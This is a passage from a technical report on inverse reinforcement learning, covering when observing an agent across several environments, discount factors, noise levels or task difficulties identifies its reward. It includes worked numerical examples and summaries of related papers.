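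They prove that unlimited feedback of all these kinds in one environment can still leave the weights undetermined. Suppose every route through one building crosses the same stretch of carpet at the same moment. Comparing routes there cannot show whether carpet is good or bad, so a learner can give it any weight. In a second building, where some routes avoid the carpet, a wrong weight can make the learner rank two routes in the wrong order. In general, this can happen when the second environment allows differences in features that no combination of differences in the first can produce.

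The kind of feedback also matters. In one small grid, five demonstrations narrowed the possible weights more than five pieces of any other feedback, because each demonstration shows that the action taken in every state along the way beats all the alternatives. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed the weights most. A demonstration never shows which of two bad routes is worse, and an observer who only watches an optimal agent can't learn this either.

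Larian and colleagues' teaching algorithm is greedy in two stages. It first lists every constraint on the weights that feedback in any of the available environments could provide, and selects environments until they can supply the whole list. It then selects the fewest pieces of feedback from those environments that cover the list. The researchers tried it on two kinds of grid, a plain one and one with lava to avoid, with 50 layouts each, and kept ten layouts back for testing.

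The learned rewards led to optimal behaviour in all the held-out layouts of the plain grid and came close in the lava grid. The same amount of randomly chosen feedback did clearly worse. The algorithm needed few layouts, from an average of 4.3 for demonstrations in the plain grid to 12 for emergency stops in the lava grid. The random method used more, 5.2 and 15 respectively, so the number of layouts alone probably does not explain its worse results. It chose both the layouts and the feedback at random, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from choosing good layouts.

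An experimenter who does not know the reward cannot use this algorithm, because she can't tell which constraints the agent's behaviour will provide. Still, the results suggest that a few well-chosen environments may be enough.

### Environments that differ too little

Two environments can satisfy the rank condition and still be a poor choice. The two-state agent whose rewards are all 0 chooses evenly between staying and switching at every discount factor. Suppose the observer knows its policy exactly at γ = 0.5, but her estimate at a second discount factor γ2 is off by one percentage point, so that the agent seems to head for state 1 in 51 per cent of cases. When she solves the equations for the two value functions, state 1 appears to be worth 0.04/(γ2 − 0.5) more than state 2. The recovered rewards should all be equal, but the largest and smallest differ by 1.5 times this amount.

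| γ2 | Second-smallest singular value | Largest ε that passes the margin test | Spread of the recovered rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| 0.55 | 0.044 | 0.040 | 1.2 |
| 0.51 | 0.0089 | 0.0088 | 6 |

The rank is the same in all three rows, but an error of one percentage point has little effect in the first row and makes equal rewards appear very different in the last. The second-smallest singular value can be used to detect this sensitivity, because it shrinks almost in proportion to the difference between the discount factors.

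The third column applies the test that Rolland and colleagues derive for transition matrices estimated with an error of ε. Errors of this size can change the stacked matrix by no more than the threshold, and no singular value can change by more than the matrix does. So if the estimated singular value is above the threshold, the true one cannot be zero.

Passing the test can take a lot of data. Rolland and colleagues also derive a bound on ε for a given number of observations. For a grid of 100 squares and four actions, this bound requires about 4.5 million observed transitions per action in each environment to guarantee an ε of 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence. Fewer may be enough in practice, because the bound covers the worst case.

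An experimenter who builds the environments knows their transition probabilities, but she still has to estimate the policies. As the table shows, even a small error in a policy can ruin the result. If she can choose among several pairs of environments, it is sensible to prefer those with a larger second-smallest singular value.

### Predicting behaviour without knowing the reward

People often infer a reward to predict what the agent will do in some third environment. The prediction can succeed even if many rewards fit the behaviour in the first two, as long as all of them lead to the same behaviour in the third. For example, an observer can't infer from the farmer's work whether she likes rain, but doesn't need to know this to predict her work in a wetter climate.

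Rolland and colleagues give an exact test. Let M12 be the stacked matrix for the two observed environments and M123 the one that also includes the third. Every reward that fits the first two policies gives the right policy in the third environment if and only if

rank(M12) = rank(M123) − |S|.

The third environment adds |S| unknowns, the values of its states. If the rank also rises by |S|, the new equations are just enough to determine these values, so they do not further restrict the first two value functions. Observing the agent in the third environment would then reveal nothing new about the reward. If the rank rises by more, some reward that fits both observed policies gives a wrong prediction. Like the rank condition, the test needs only the transition probabilities and discount factors.

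In the investment model, the two observed environments leave much of the reward undetermined. The test still succeeds for a third environment where the standard deviation of the productivity shocks is 0.6, at least 15 times as large as in either observed environment. The predicted investment there matches that of a firm with the true reward. The prediction could fail if machines wore out faster in the third environment, because the hidden shaping by functions of capital could then affect investment.

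In the windy grid, four agents in different environments were enough for such a prediction, and further agents did not narrow the set of possible rewards. The grid has 400 states, one for each combination of 100 squares and four wind directions. At each step the agent moves and the wind pushes it one square further. The environments differ only in how often the wind blows from each direction. With four agents, the test for a new wind distribution succeeded. Rolland and colleagues found a reward that fitted the four agents but differed from the true reward, and both rewards gave the same policy under the new wind distribution.

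They conjecture that the number four is related to the four wind directions. A simple count supports this. The frequencies of the four directions must add up to one, so a wind distribution has only three free numbers, and any new distribution is a weighted combination of four sufficiently different ones. The first four agents together therefore already cover the wind conditions that a fifth would face.

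When only the discount factor changes, behaviour at two values often predicts behaviour at any third. Rolland and colleagues prove this for environments where at least one action commutes with all the others, meaning that taking the two actions in either order leads to the same places with the same probabilities. On an open grid, going up and then right ends on the same square as going right and then up. The edges of a grid break this rule, but the prediction still worked in the windy grid, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. It can't simply be dropped, though, because in the example with three states and two actions, two discount factors neither identify the reward nor guarantee a correct prediction at a third. The two ranks there are 4 and 8, and 4 is less than 8 − 3 = 5.

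### When the rewards disagree

If the test fails, the rewards that fit the observations lead to different behaviour in the new environment. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) considers how to choose a policy for that environment. Many existing methods pick any reward that fits, which may not be the right one. A more cautious method chooses the policy with the smallest worst-case loss over all the rewards that fit. This can be too cautious, and it is usually hard to compute.

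They favour a third approach, which minimises the average loss. The total reward of a policy is a linear function of the individual rewards, so planning with the average of all the candidate rewards gives the policy with the smallest average loss. The average depends on how one weights the candidates. Lazzati and Metelli show that giving equal weight to every reward between −1 and 1 makes some policies more likely than others before any observation, and they propose weights that avoid this bias.

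Such a policy is for acting on the agent's behalf, not for forecasting what the agent will do. At the rebuilt crossing, the person who does not want the large prize takes the small one 73 per cent of the time, and the person who wants the large prize but dislikes the maze almost always takes the small one. An observer who cannot tell them apart doesn't know which frequency to forecast. An assistant choosing for either of them should still take the small prize, because it is the better option under both rewards.

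Passing the rank test does not guarantee a good prediction from real data, because the test assumes that the observer knows the policy in every state. Changing the environment may send the agent to states it seldom visited before. Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of commuters who have to find new routes when a train line closes. Each commuter's past journeys cover only a small part of the network, so the researchers combine many commuters' records, assuming that a few shared patterns account for the differences in their choices.

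## What happens to these results when the way the agent plans is unknown?

The theorems about two environments assume that the observer knows the agent's noise level λ and its discount factor in each environment. They also assume that the agent has the same rewards in both environments, knows the true transition probabilities, and calculates the value of every action through to the end of the task without effort, however far away the end is. An experimenter can set the transition probabilities but has to guess most of the rest, and some wrong guesses undermine the results much more than others.

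### Unknown noise

People may choose more erratically in one environment than in another, for instance because they are tired. At the crossing, an observer may then be unable to tell apart rewards that a second discount factor had distinguished. Suppose a person takes the small prize 73 per cent of the time when γ is 0.9 and 99.3 per cent of the time when γ is lowered to 0.5. If λ stayed at 1, the small prize must now be better by 5, so she wants the large prize and dislikes the maze. But if λ fell to 0.2, an advantage of 1 produces the same frequency, and she may not want the large prize at all.

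The crossing offers only one choice, and a single frequency cannot reveal both an advantage and a noise level. A larger environment offers many choices with the same λ, and the counting argument of Rolland and colleagues extends to it in a few lines. Let λ1 and λ2 be the unknown noise levels. Setting the two formulas for the reward equal gives, for every state and action,

λ1 log π1(a|s) + v1(s) − γ1 Σ T1(s'|s,a) v1(s') − λ2 log π2(a|s) − v2(s) + γ2 Σ T2(s'|s,a) v2(s') = 0.

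The logarithms are known, so the equations are still linear, but they now have 2|S| + 2 unknowns. The stacked matrix gains two columns, one containing the values of log π1 and the other the values of −log π2.

These equations never determine the reward's additive constant, which is harmless, and they no longer determine its scale because the observer knows neither noise level. The rank therefore cannot exceed 2|S|. If it equals 2|S|, every solution is a multiple of the true one plus a constant shift. The multiple must be positive because noise levels are positive, so the observer knows the reward up to a constant and a positive scale factor, as well as the ratio of λ2 to λ1. If the rank is lower, some other reward also fits, unless one of the policies gives every action the same probability. Such a policy lowers the rank without allowing new rewards, because it is compatible with any noise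 level.

For example, suppose the agent with two states can stay or switch, and staying is worth 1 more than switching in both states. The states are then equally valuable, so the discount factor does not affect its choices. It stays 73 per cent of the time when the noise level is λ1 = 1, and 62 per cent of the time when it is λ2 = 2. An observer who assumes a noise level of 1 in both environments finds that no reward fits. If she leaves both noise levels open and the discount factors are 0.5 and 0.9, the rank is 4, as required. She can then work out from the equations that λ2 is twice λ1 and that staying is worth λ1 more than switching.

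An observer who doesn't know the noise therefore loses only the scale of the reward and needs only one more independent equation. She doesn't need the extra equation if she knows that λ is the same in both environments. However, the enlarged matrix contains the policies, so an experimenter can no longer check its rank before observing any agents.

### Unknown discounting

An unknown discount factor is a bigger problem. When γ and v are both unknown, the equations are no longer linear because they contain the product of the two, so we cannot use the rank to tell how many solutions they have. Ending a task at random does not remove this difficulty, because it changes the discount factor by a known ratio, and both the old and new values still depend on the agent's unknown patience.

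In a single environment, every discount factor is consistent with the observed choices. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, prove that once an analyst fixes the discount factor, the noise distribution and the rewards of one reference action, exactly one set of remaining rewards reproduces those choices. If she fixes them differently, she can find another set that fits just as well. She can even set the discount factor, γ, to zero, so the choices of someone who plans ahead are always consistent with never looking ahead. Magnac and Thesmar credit Manski with proving this last point in 1993. In practice, economists often just assume a value such as 0.95.

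To learn whether an agent values the future, researchers look for a variable that affects expected future rewards but not the present reward. A textbook's expected resale price is an example. It doesn't affect what a student learns from the book this term, so if she is more willing to buy when she expects a high resale price, she must give some weight to the future. Researchers have used similar arguments for game consoles, where the expected quality of future games varies, and for green technology, where future regulation varies.

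Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, work out what such a variable can reveal. Let a0 be a reference action with a reward of 0 in every state. The formula for a single environment, applied to a0, gives

v(s) = −λ log π(a0|s) + γ Σ T(s'|s,a0) v(s'),

so for any assumed γ, the observed choices determine v. Comparing another action a with a0 gives

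λ log(π(a|s)/π(a0|s)) = r(s,a) + γ Σ [T(s'|s,a) − T(s'|s,a0)] v(s').

If two states differ only in the expected resale price, r(s,a) is the same in both, so subtracting one equation from the other removes the reward. The left side is then the observed change in choices, and the only unknown on the right is γ.

This does not always determine γ, because v also depends on γ and the equation can have several solutions. Suppose λ is 1 and the variable adds 1 to the reward one step after an action but subtracts 1 from the reward two steps after it. The change in log odds is then γ − γ². An observed change of 0.16 fits both γ = 0.2, which describes a very impatient person, and γ = 0.8, which describes a fairly patient one.

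Abbring and Daljord prove that, apart from values near one, only finitely many discount factors can fit if the variable shifts the expected future. For some problems, including those where the agent decides when to stop, they prove that only one discount factor can fit. Magnac and Thesmar had already found a condition that guarantees a single value, but it requires a certain combination of present and future rewards to stay the same. Abbring and Daljord consider this requirement hard to justify in applications, and note that applied papers often cite the theorem as if only the present reward had to stay the same.

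A second such variable helps, because the true discount factor must solve both equations. It also makes the assumptions easier to test, since there may be no discount factor that solves both if one of the variables does affect the present reward. Schneider's *Identification of Time Preferences* uses a different source of variation, the chance that a person's choice will be restricted. If outside events change this chance, the change determines γ uniquely, and the analyst does not have to fix the rewards of a reference action.

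Many people also appear to be present-biased, meaning that they discount all future rewards by an extra factor β relative to immediate ones. A reward one step away then has weight βγ, and a reward two steps away has weight βγ². *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that identifying β and γ requires at least two restrictions of this kind. In a three-period task, the agent weights third-period rewards by βγ when choosing in the second period. Its first-period choices also depend on rewards two steps away, so they supply the second equation.

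These methods measure how strongly choices respond to the future, whatever the reason. The person at the crossing who looks only one step ahead would not change her choice if the large prize doubled, so an economist would estimate her discount factor as zero. But she may be perfectly patient and not have thought about the prize.

### Discounting that is not exponential

Limited planning can be described as a form of discounting. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) allows any discount function d(t), the weight of a reward t steps away. The usual choice is exponential, γ^t. For a planner with a fixed horizon, d(t) is 1 up to some number of steps and 0 after that. Hyperbolic discounting, which many psychologists think describes people better than exponential discounting, uses weights such as 1/(1 + t).

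Only exponential discounting keeps an agent's preferences consistent as time passes. In Skalse and Abate's example, an agent can buy a gym membership, exercise and enjoy the results in three successive steps, with rewards of −1, −16 and 30. If the agent weights these rewards by 1, 1/2 and 1/3, the plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so the agent prefers it to going home, which is worth 0. Once the agent has bought the membership, the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so the agent now prefers to go home.

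The agent's behavior then depends on how it deals with its own inconsistency. A resolute agent keeps to the plan and exercises. A naive agent buys the membership but doesn't exercise. A sophisticated agent foresees that it wouldn't exercise, so it never buys the membership. All three have the same rewards and discount function, so an observer who knows both still needs to know which kind of agent she is watching to predict what it will do.

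Even an observer who knows how the agent plans cannot fully identify its reward. For naive and sophisticated agents that choose with noise, Skalse and Abate prove that the policy determines the reward up to an adapted form of potential shaping, which leaves one free number for each state, as with exponential discounting. They also show that, in almost any environment that is certain to end, the inferred reward cannot predict what an agent with the same rewards but a different discount function would do, unless the two functions give the same weight to a reward one step away. This is because, for every reward, there is another that produces the same policy under the first function but a different policy under the second.

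Therefore, even an observer who knows exactly how a short-sighted person plans cannot work out from one environment what she would choose if she planned fully with exponential discounting. This limits any attempt to infer from people's hurried choices what they would want on reflection. But the theorem covers only a single environment. The same ambiguity makes a second discount factor informative, as it was at the crossing.

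### Assuming the wrong discount factor or transitions

If the observer is wrong about the agent's discount factor or its beliefs, the true reward usually drops out of consideration altogether. Suppose the agent plans with transition probabilities T and discount factor γ, while the observer assumes T' and γ'. The reward functions she considers are those of the form

λ log π(a|s) + u(s) − γ' Σ T'(s'|s,a) u(s'),

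for any function u. The true reward is among them only if

v(s) − γ Σ T(s'|s,a) v(s') = u(s) − γ' Σ T'(s'|s,a) u(s') for every s and a.

Cao and colleagues use this equation to define a value-distinguishing pair. If the agent's real situation and the assumed one form such a pair, the equation holds only when v is constant. So unless every state is equally valuable to the agent, none of the observer's candidates is the true reward, even up to a constant. The differences between two environments that help the observer identify the reward when she can tell them apart also mislead her when she confuses them.

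Setting u equal to v gives a candidate that differs from the true reward only by the effect of the mistake on the discounted next value. A slightly wrong discount factor therefore does little harm if the values are moderate. Suppose the observer at the crossing assumes a discount factor of 0.88 instead of 0.9 and already knows that entering the maze has a reward of −9. She infers that the large prize is worth 10.2 instead of 10. If the maze had a reward of −90 and the prize were worth 100, she would infer 102.3, an error of more than twice the value of the small prize. The person would behave in exactly the same way in both cases, so she cannot tell from the 73 per cent which one she is in.

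Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether a mostly accurate model of an agent leads to a mostly accurate reward. For each of the standard models, they derive necessary and sufficient conditions for how far the agent's real policy may depart from the model before the inference goes wrong. They expect every model of human behaviour to contain some error, except perhaps in very narrow domains. They also cite Freedman and colleagues (2020), who found that mistakes about which options a person could choose from sometimes had catastrophic effects on the inferred reward.

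### A planner about which nothing is known

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward function fits an agent's behaviour when the agent's planner is unknown. The proof is almost trivial, because for any policy one can define a planner that produces it whatever the rewards are.

They describe three such degenerate explanations. In the first, the agent has a reward of 0 everywhere and a planner that ignores rewards. In the second, the agent greedily maximizes its immediate reward, which is 1 for whatever action it takes and 0 for every other. The third reverses both parts of the second, so the agent gets a reward of −1 for whatever it does and always picks the action with the lowest reward. Reversing both the reward and the planner in any explanation leaves the agent's behavior the same. For example, someone who wants the small prize and chooses well behaves exactly like someone who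 hates it and always chooses what is worst for her.

Observing the agent in more environments can rule out at most the greedy explanation and its reversal. If rewards must be the same in both environments, a reward for the agent's original actions no longer fits when the agent acts differently in the second. The planner that ignores rewards still fits, because a planner maps each environment to a policy and can be defined to return the observed policy in each one. The true explanation with both its planner and its reward negated also fits, since the two minus signs cancel in every environment.

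This reversal already appears in the equations with unknown noise. Multiplying the true solution by −1 gives another solution, with the opposite reward and negative noise levels. A negative noise level λ describes an agent that takes worse actions exponentially more often. Adding rows to the matrix cannot exclude the negated solution, so we can exclude it only by assuming that λ is positive.

Scientists normally prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Any planner and reward function that fit the behaviour are enough to compute the policy, so together they cannot be much simpler than the policy. A planner that ignores rewards consists of the policy and a few extra instructions, so it is about as simple as an explanation can be. Reversing both the planner and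 the reward function leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds only two minus signs. A preference for simplicity therefore does not favour a sensible account of what a person wants over its exact opposite, even if we also penalise long computations.

They also argue that the sensible explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones because it has to specify how large each human bias is. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant digits influenced what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which behaviour is rational, so the policy alone cannot settle such details. The claim about the sensible explanation's complexity is a conjecture with supporting arguments. The results about degenerate and reversed explanations are proved, but they assume a reasonable programming language, because one could design a language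 in which any chosen explanation has the shortest program.

The practical consequences could be severe. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever an assistant does on a person's behalf, some reward that fits the person's behaviour makes the assistant's loss at least half the largest possible loss.

### Which assumptions are enough

People still judge each other's wishes all the time, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a few will be enough.

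In one of their examples, a poker player, Alice, calls a bet by Bob. She may want to win money and think, from the cards on the table, that she probably has the better hand. Or she may want Bob to win and think, from his confidence, that he has the better hand. Observing her in a different environment, where she knows Bob's cards, would show which outcome she wants, but only if we make an assumption about her planner, namely that she then acts on what she wants.

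Rewards can sometimes be identified with only weak assumptions about how the agent plans. Amin and Singh designed choices between staying and gambling for an experimenter with complete control. Each option gives a constant average reward, so the better one stays better even under hyperbolic discounting. If the agent takes the better option more than half the time, the experimenter can find every state's reward up to an additive constant and a positive scale factor without knowing γ, λ or h.

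The observer still has to assume that the agent wants the same things in every environment, believes the stated probabilities, and judges a gamble by its average reward. People who weigh losses more heavily than equal gains violate the last assumption. The observer also needs more control over the environment than most experiments allow.

An observer with less control can assume that the planner belongs to a known family with a few unknown parameters. Observing the agent in two environments then also tests this assumption. With 100 states and five actions, there are 500 equations, of which at most 199 are independent if the observer knows the noise levels. If she assumes the wrong planner, some of the rest will usually fail to hold, as happened with the wrong noise level in the two-state example. The test does not catch every mistake. For example, rebuilding the crossing did not reveal that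 the person was looking only one step ahead.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, used simulations to measure how much it matters to model the agent's planning correctly. They changed one part of the agent's calculation at a time. Some agents were too optimistic, some overestimated their control over chance events, and some looked only a few steps ahead. The agents faced random environments with ten states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. An observer then updated her beliefs about the reward from the agents' actions.

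An observer who treated a systematically biased agent as soft-optimal could end up with worse beliefs than if she had ignored its behaviour. In a small grid, for example, a short-sighted agent went to a nearby reward because it had not seen a better one further away. An observer who assumed the agent planned fully concluded that the nearby reward could not be much worse than the distant one.

However, a bias often helped the observer when she knew what it was. For every bias except one in how agents perceive gains and losses, some strength of the bias revealed more about the reward than perfectly rational behaviour did. In another case on the grid, a fully rational agent always walked to the larger of two rewards, so its behaviour did not show whether the smaller one was worth anything. An agent that looked five steps ahead went to the smaller one whenever that reward was worth something.

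The same happened in a driving simulation with four possible rewards. Drivers who planned three steps ahead revealed about half of the information needed to tell the rewards apart, while drivers who planned seven steps ahead revealed almost none. Short-sightedness can therefore make nearby rewards easier to infer, although it hides distant ones, as at the crossing.

In many cases, an observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength made much better inferences than one who assumed soft-optimal choice. Limited planning depth and a low discount factor are both kinds of short-sightedness, and an observer who mistook one for the other still did better than one who assumed full planning at the normal discount factor. These were simulated agents, each with a single known kind of bias, and the observer had a complete list of possible rewards. Real people combine several biases, some of which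 may still be undiscovered.

Confusing planning depth with discounting can also lead to wrong predictions about behaviour under new conditions. A person may ignore a distant prize because she is impatient or because she hasn't looked that far ahead, and more time to think might change her choice only in the second case.

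## When does varying task difficulty identify rewards despite unknown planning costs?

Someone may pass up a large, distant prize because she doesn't want it or because planning a route to it is too much trouble. An experimenter can test which by giving her, at the crossing, a map of the maze with the route drawn on it. This makes the planning easier without changing the prize, the maze or the walk. If she now goes for the prize, she presumably wanted it all along.

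That conclusion depends on several assumptions, which are easiest to see in a model with a single choice.

### A near prize and a far one

Suppose a person chooses many times between a near prize, which she can take without thinking, and a far prize, which she can reach only after planning k steps. She knows what both prizes are and how hard the route is. Let Δr be the reward of the far option minus that of the near one, counting the walk and the wait but not the planning. Each step of planning costs c, so the far option is better by Δr − ck. The log-odds of choosing it, meaning the logarithm of the probability that she takes the far prize divided by the probability that she takes the near one, are

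log-odds = β(Δr − ck), where β = 1/λ.

This β measures how consistently she chooses and is not the present-bias factor that economists also call β. The model is an illustration devised for this report, and its percentages are invented. It uses the choice rule of a soft-optimal agent, but also subtracts the planning cost from the value of the far option.

Suppose she takes the far prize 38 per cent of the time when k is 4. The log-odds are then −0.5, which gives one equation for two unknowns, βΔr and βc. With β set to 1, all three rows of this table fit that equation.

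| Δr | c | Takes the far prize at k = 4 | Takes the far prize at k = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | 38% | 38% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 38% | 82% |
| 3.5 | 1 | 38% | 97% |

In the first row, she likes the far prize less than the near one and her planning cost is zero. In the last row, she wants the far prize badly and her planning cost is high. If planning costs cannot be negative, we can infer from the 38 per cent only that Δr is at least −0.5.

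The last column distinguishes the rows. Suppose the experimenter provides the map, so that k is 0, and the person takes the far prize 82 per cent of the time. The log-odds are 1.5 and no planning is needed, so βΔr = 1.5. Four steps of planning lowered the log-odds by 2, so βc = 0.5 and c/Δr = 1/3. Each step therefore offsets a third of the far prize's advantage, and at three steps she would be indifferent.

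To express these numbers in dollars, the experimenter adds a dollar to the far prize in the easy task. If the person then chooses it 92 per cent of the time instead of 82, the log-odds have risen by 1, so β is 1 per dollar, Δr is $1.50 and c is $0.50. The easy task is the right one for this test because in the hard task a larger prize might also change how hard the person is willing to think.

Estimating the dollar scale precisely takes a lot of data. With 100 choices at each prize, the standard error of β is about 0.45 on an estimate of 1, because log-odds are estimated imprecisely when percentages are far from 50. The standard error falls to 0.29 if the experimenter instead takes one dollar off the far prize in one version and two dollars off in another, because the model then predicts percentages closer to 50 (62 and 38 per cent).

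In this calculation the estimate of Δr comes from the easy task alone. The hard task is used only to estimate the cost of planning, which an observer needs to forecast choices in other hard tasks. This makes the estimate of Δr fairly robust to wrong assumptions about planning. Suppose the person doesn't weigh up costs at all. When k is 4, she plans on 46 per cent of occasions and otherwise takes the near prize without thinking. She then takes the far prize 0.46 × 82 = 38 per cent of the time, as before. The observer would be wrong to infer a planning cost of $0.50 per step, but the estimate of $1.50 for Δr would still be correct.

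### Rewards that change with difficulty

The calculation assumes that Δr is the same with and without the map. Under this exclusion assumption, the manipulation changes how much the person thinks, or has to think, but not what she values. Economists make a similar assumption when they use a textbook's resale price to measure patience.

Some people may enjoy puzzles. Suppose each step of planning costs the person $0.80 in effort and gives her $0.30 of pleasure. She then chooses as if planning cost $0.50 per step and gave no pleasure. The estimate of Δr is still right, since the map removes the pleasure along with the effort, but forecasts can go wrong. If practice halves the effort, the net cost falls to $0.10 per step, and at k = 4 she takes the far prize 75 per cent of the time. An observer who assumed that the $0.50 was all effort would expect practice to reduce the cost to $0.25 and would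 forecast 62 per cent. If the pleasure exceeds the effort, she chooses the far prize more often as it gets harder to reach. The estimate of c is then negative, so the observer can at least tell that something is wrong.

The estimate of the reward itself fails if using the map makes the far prize worth less to her. Suppose the far option is worth $1.50 more to her than the near one when she finds the way herself, but only $0.50 more when she is shown the way. With the map, she takes the far prize 62 per cent of the time. The observer concludes that Δr is $0.50 and c is $0.25, but when she has to find her own way, Δr is $1.50 and c is $0.50.

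A careless design can break the assumption even if the person's tastes are stable. Harder mazes are often longer, so the prize also comes later. Suppose the near prize is worth $1 and the far one $2.50, each of the four planning steps also delays the far prize by one step, and γ is 0.9. The delay alone reduces the value of the far prize to $1.64. If the log-odds fall by 2, the delay accounts for 0.86 of the fall and planning for the rest, so the true c is about $0.28, not the $0.50 we would infer if we ignored the delay. A lower chance of finding the prize in a harder maze has the same effect. This is why the experimenter at the crossing changes the map and not the maze.

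An observer cannot use choices in these tasks to test the exclusion assumption, except when the estimates are absurd. If both the reward and the cost may depend on k, the person's behaviour depends only on the difference between them, so for any cost the observer proposes, some reward fits the same behaviour. Evidence for the assumption must come from elsewhere, for instance from choices that involve no planning but that the same manipulation might affect.

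### When planning is never free

Many tasks always require some planning. Suppose the observer sees the person only at k = 2, where she takes the far prize 62 per cent of the time (log-odds 0.5), and at k = 4, where she takes it 38 per cent of the time (log-odds −0.5). Let C(k) be the total cost of planning k steps. Her choices depend on Δr − C(k), so adding the same amount to Δr and to the cost at every difficulty leaves them unchanged. The observer therefore cannot determine Δr from these choices alone, even by adding more levels of difficulty.

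She can fix it by assuming a shape for the cost. If the cost is proportional to k, the log-odds lie on a straight line, and extending the line back to k = 0 gives βΔr = 1.5. If the cost is proportional to k², the two equations are βΔr − 4b = 0.5 and βΔr − 16b = −0.5, where b is the unknown constant of proportionality multiplied by β. Solving them gives b = 1/12 and βΔr of about 0.83. The next table adds two other shapes: one in which each further step adds less cost than the one before, and one in which the cost roughly doubles with each step, as it might if the person had to consider every branch of a maze.

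| Cost proportional to | βΔr | k = 0 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| √k | 2.9 | 95% | 62% | 38% | 22% |
| k | 1.5 | 82% | 62% | 38% | 18% |
| k² | 0.83 | 70% | 62% | 38% | 10% |
| 2^k − 1 | 0.75 | 68% | 62% | 38% | 1% |

All four shapes fit the two observed tasks exactly. A third task at k = 6 can rule some of them out, although distinguishing 18 per cent from 22 per cent would require observing many choices. But the reward estimate depends on the planning cost of the first two steps, which no observation at k = 2 or above can reveal.

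A weaker assumption gives a range for βΔr. Suppose the planning cost is zero at zero steps and each further step adds at least as much as the one before. The log-odds fell by 1 between k = 2 and k = 4, so the first two steps lowered them by at most 1. Then βΔr lies between 0.5 and 1.5, so if the far prize required no planning, the person would take it between 62 and 82 per cent of the time.

A fixed cost of starting to plan violates this assumption, and the observer cannot detect it. Suppose it takes the person $1 worth of effort to start planning, then $0.50 per step, and the far option is worth $2.50 more to her than the near one. With β at 1 per dollar, her log-odds are 0.5 at k = 2, −0.5 at k = 4 and −1.5 at k = 6. A person with no starting cost and a Δr of $1.50 would have the same log-odds. If planning were free, she would take the far option 92 per cent of the time, but the straight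 line predicts 82 per cent.

Observing a task at k = 0 solves this problem only if planning really costs nothing there, or costs the same for both options. If reading the map is a chore the person would pay $0.20 to avoid, the estimate of Δr is $0.20 too low. The experimenter might have a guide lead the way to whichever prize the person chooses, so that both options take equally little thought and the planning cost cancels from the comparison.

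In *Inverse Decision Modeling*, Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) point out that an analyst has to assume something about how an agent plans, but doesn't have to assume that the agent is perfectly rational. They divide everything that produces behaviour into a part the analyst fixes and a part she infers. In the example with the prizes, she only needs to fix the cost of one task. She can then infer the reward, as well as the cost of every other task, whatever shape the cost has.

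Simulations in *Reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning with system 1 and system 2* show that assuming the wrong cost shape can cause serious errors in a larger problem. The cost there is the effort of overriding an impulse rather than of planning, but it is also subtracted from reward. The agent has two reward functions. The impulsive one gives a doughnut 1 and a kale smoothie 0, and the reflective one gives the doughnut −1 and the smoothie 1. The agent maximises the reflective reward minus a control cost proportional to the impulsive reward the agent gives up.

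Kale gives 2 more units of reflective reward than the doughnut and 1 less unit of impulsive reward, so the agent chooses kale as long as the cost of control is at most 2 per unit of impulsive reward. If it chooses today what to eat tomorrow, with discount factors of 0.99 for the reflective reward and 0.6 for the impulsive one, it chooses kale up to a cost of 3.3. At a cost of 3, it eats the doughnut today and orders kale for tomorrow. The choice reverses while both reward functions stay the same, because postponing the snack changes the relative cost of control.

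In the simulations, the agent walked around a grid with a doughnut and a smoothie. An observer who assumed a single reward and no control cost concluded that the agent liked doughnuts, because it ate the doughnut whenever it started nearby. She made this mistake even though she knew the true discount factors and had 50 recorded walks from every starting square. An assistant that relied on her conclusion would offer doughnuts to an agent whose reflective reward for them is negative.

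Two versions of the agent differed only in how they computed the control cost. The first computed it as if impulse would govern all later steps, and the second used the steps it would actually take. Observers who assumed the right version recovered the order of the rewards. An observer who assumed the first version when the agent was the second got the order wrong, so knowing that a cost existed was not enough. The opposite mistake did not cause this error.

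### Noise instead of cost

Difficult tasks may also make people choose more erratically. If difficulty only raises the noise level, the log-odds are Δr/λ(k), where λ(k) is the noise level at difficulty k. As λ(k) grows, the log-odds shrink towards zero but keep their sign. A person who prefers the far prize in the easy task therefore takes it closer to half the time as the task gets harder, but never less than half. With a planning cost, she takes it less than half the time once ck exceeds Δr.

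A simple diagnostic is whether the rate crosses 50 per cent. A fall from 82 to 38 per cent does, so noise alone cannot explain it. About 70 choices in the hard task are enough to put 38 per cent two standard errors below 50.

If the share of far-prize choices falls but stays above 50 per cent, the cause is ambiguous. For example, if the person takes the far prize 82 per cent of the time at k = 0 and 62 per cent at k = 2, either a planning cost of 0.5 per step or a tripling of the noise could explain the fall. Harder tasks may distinguish the two, because a cost that keeps growing will eventually push the share below 50 per cent, which noise alone would not do.

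A person who dislikes mazes, or who thinks she will get lost, will also cross the line, so crossing it does not prove that planning is costly either. Noise need not push choices toward 50 per cent. With one near prize and two far ones, a person choosing purely at random picks each prize a third of the time. If the experimenter records the prize she reaches rather than the one she set out for, aimless wandering may end at the near prize most of the time.

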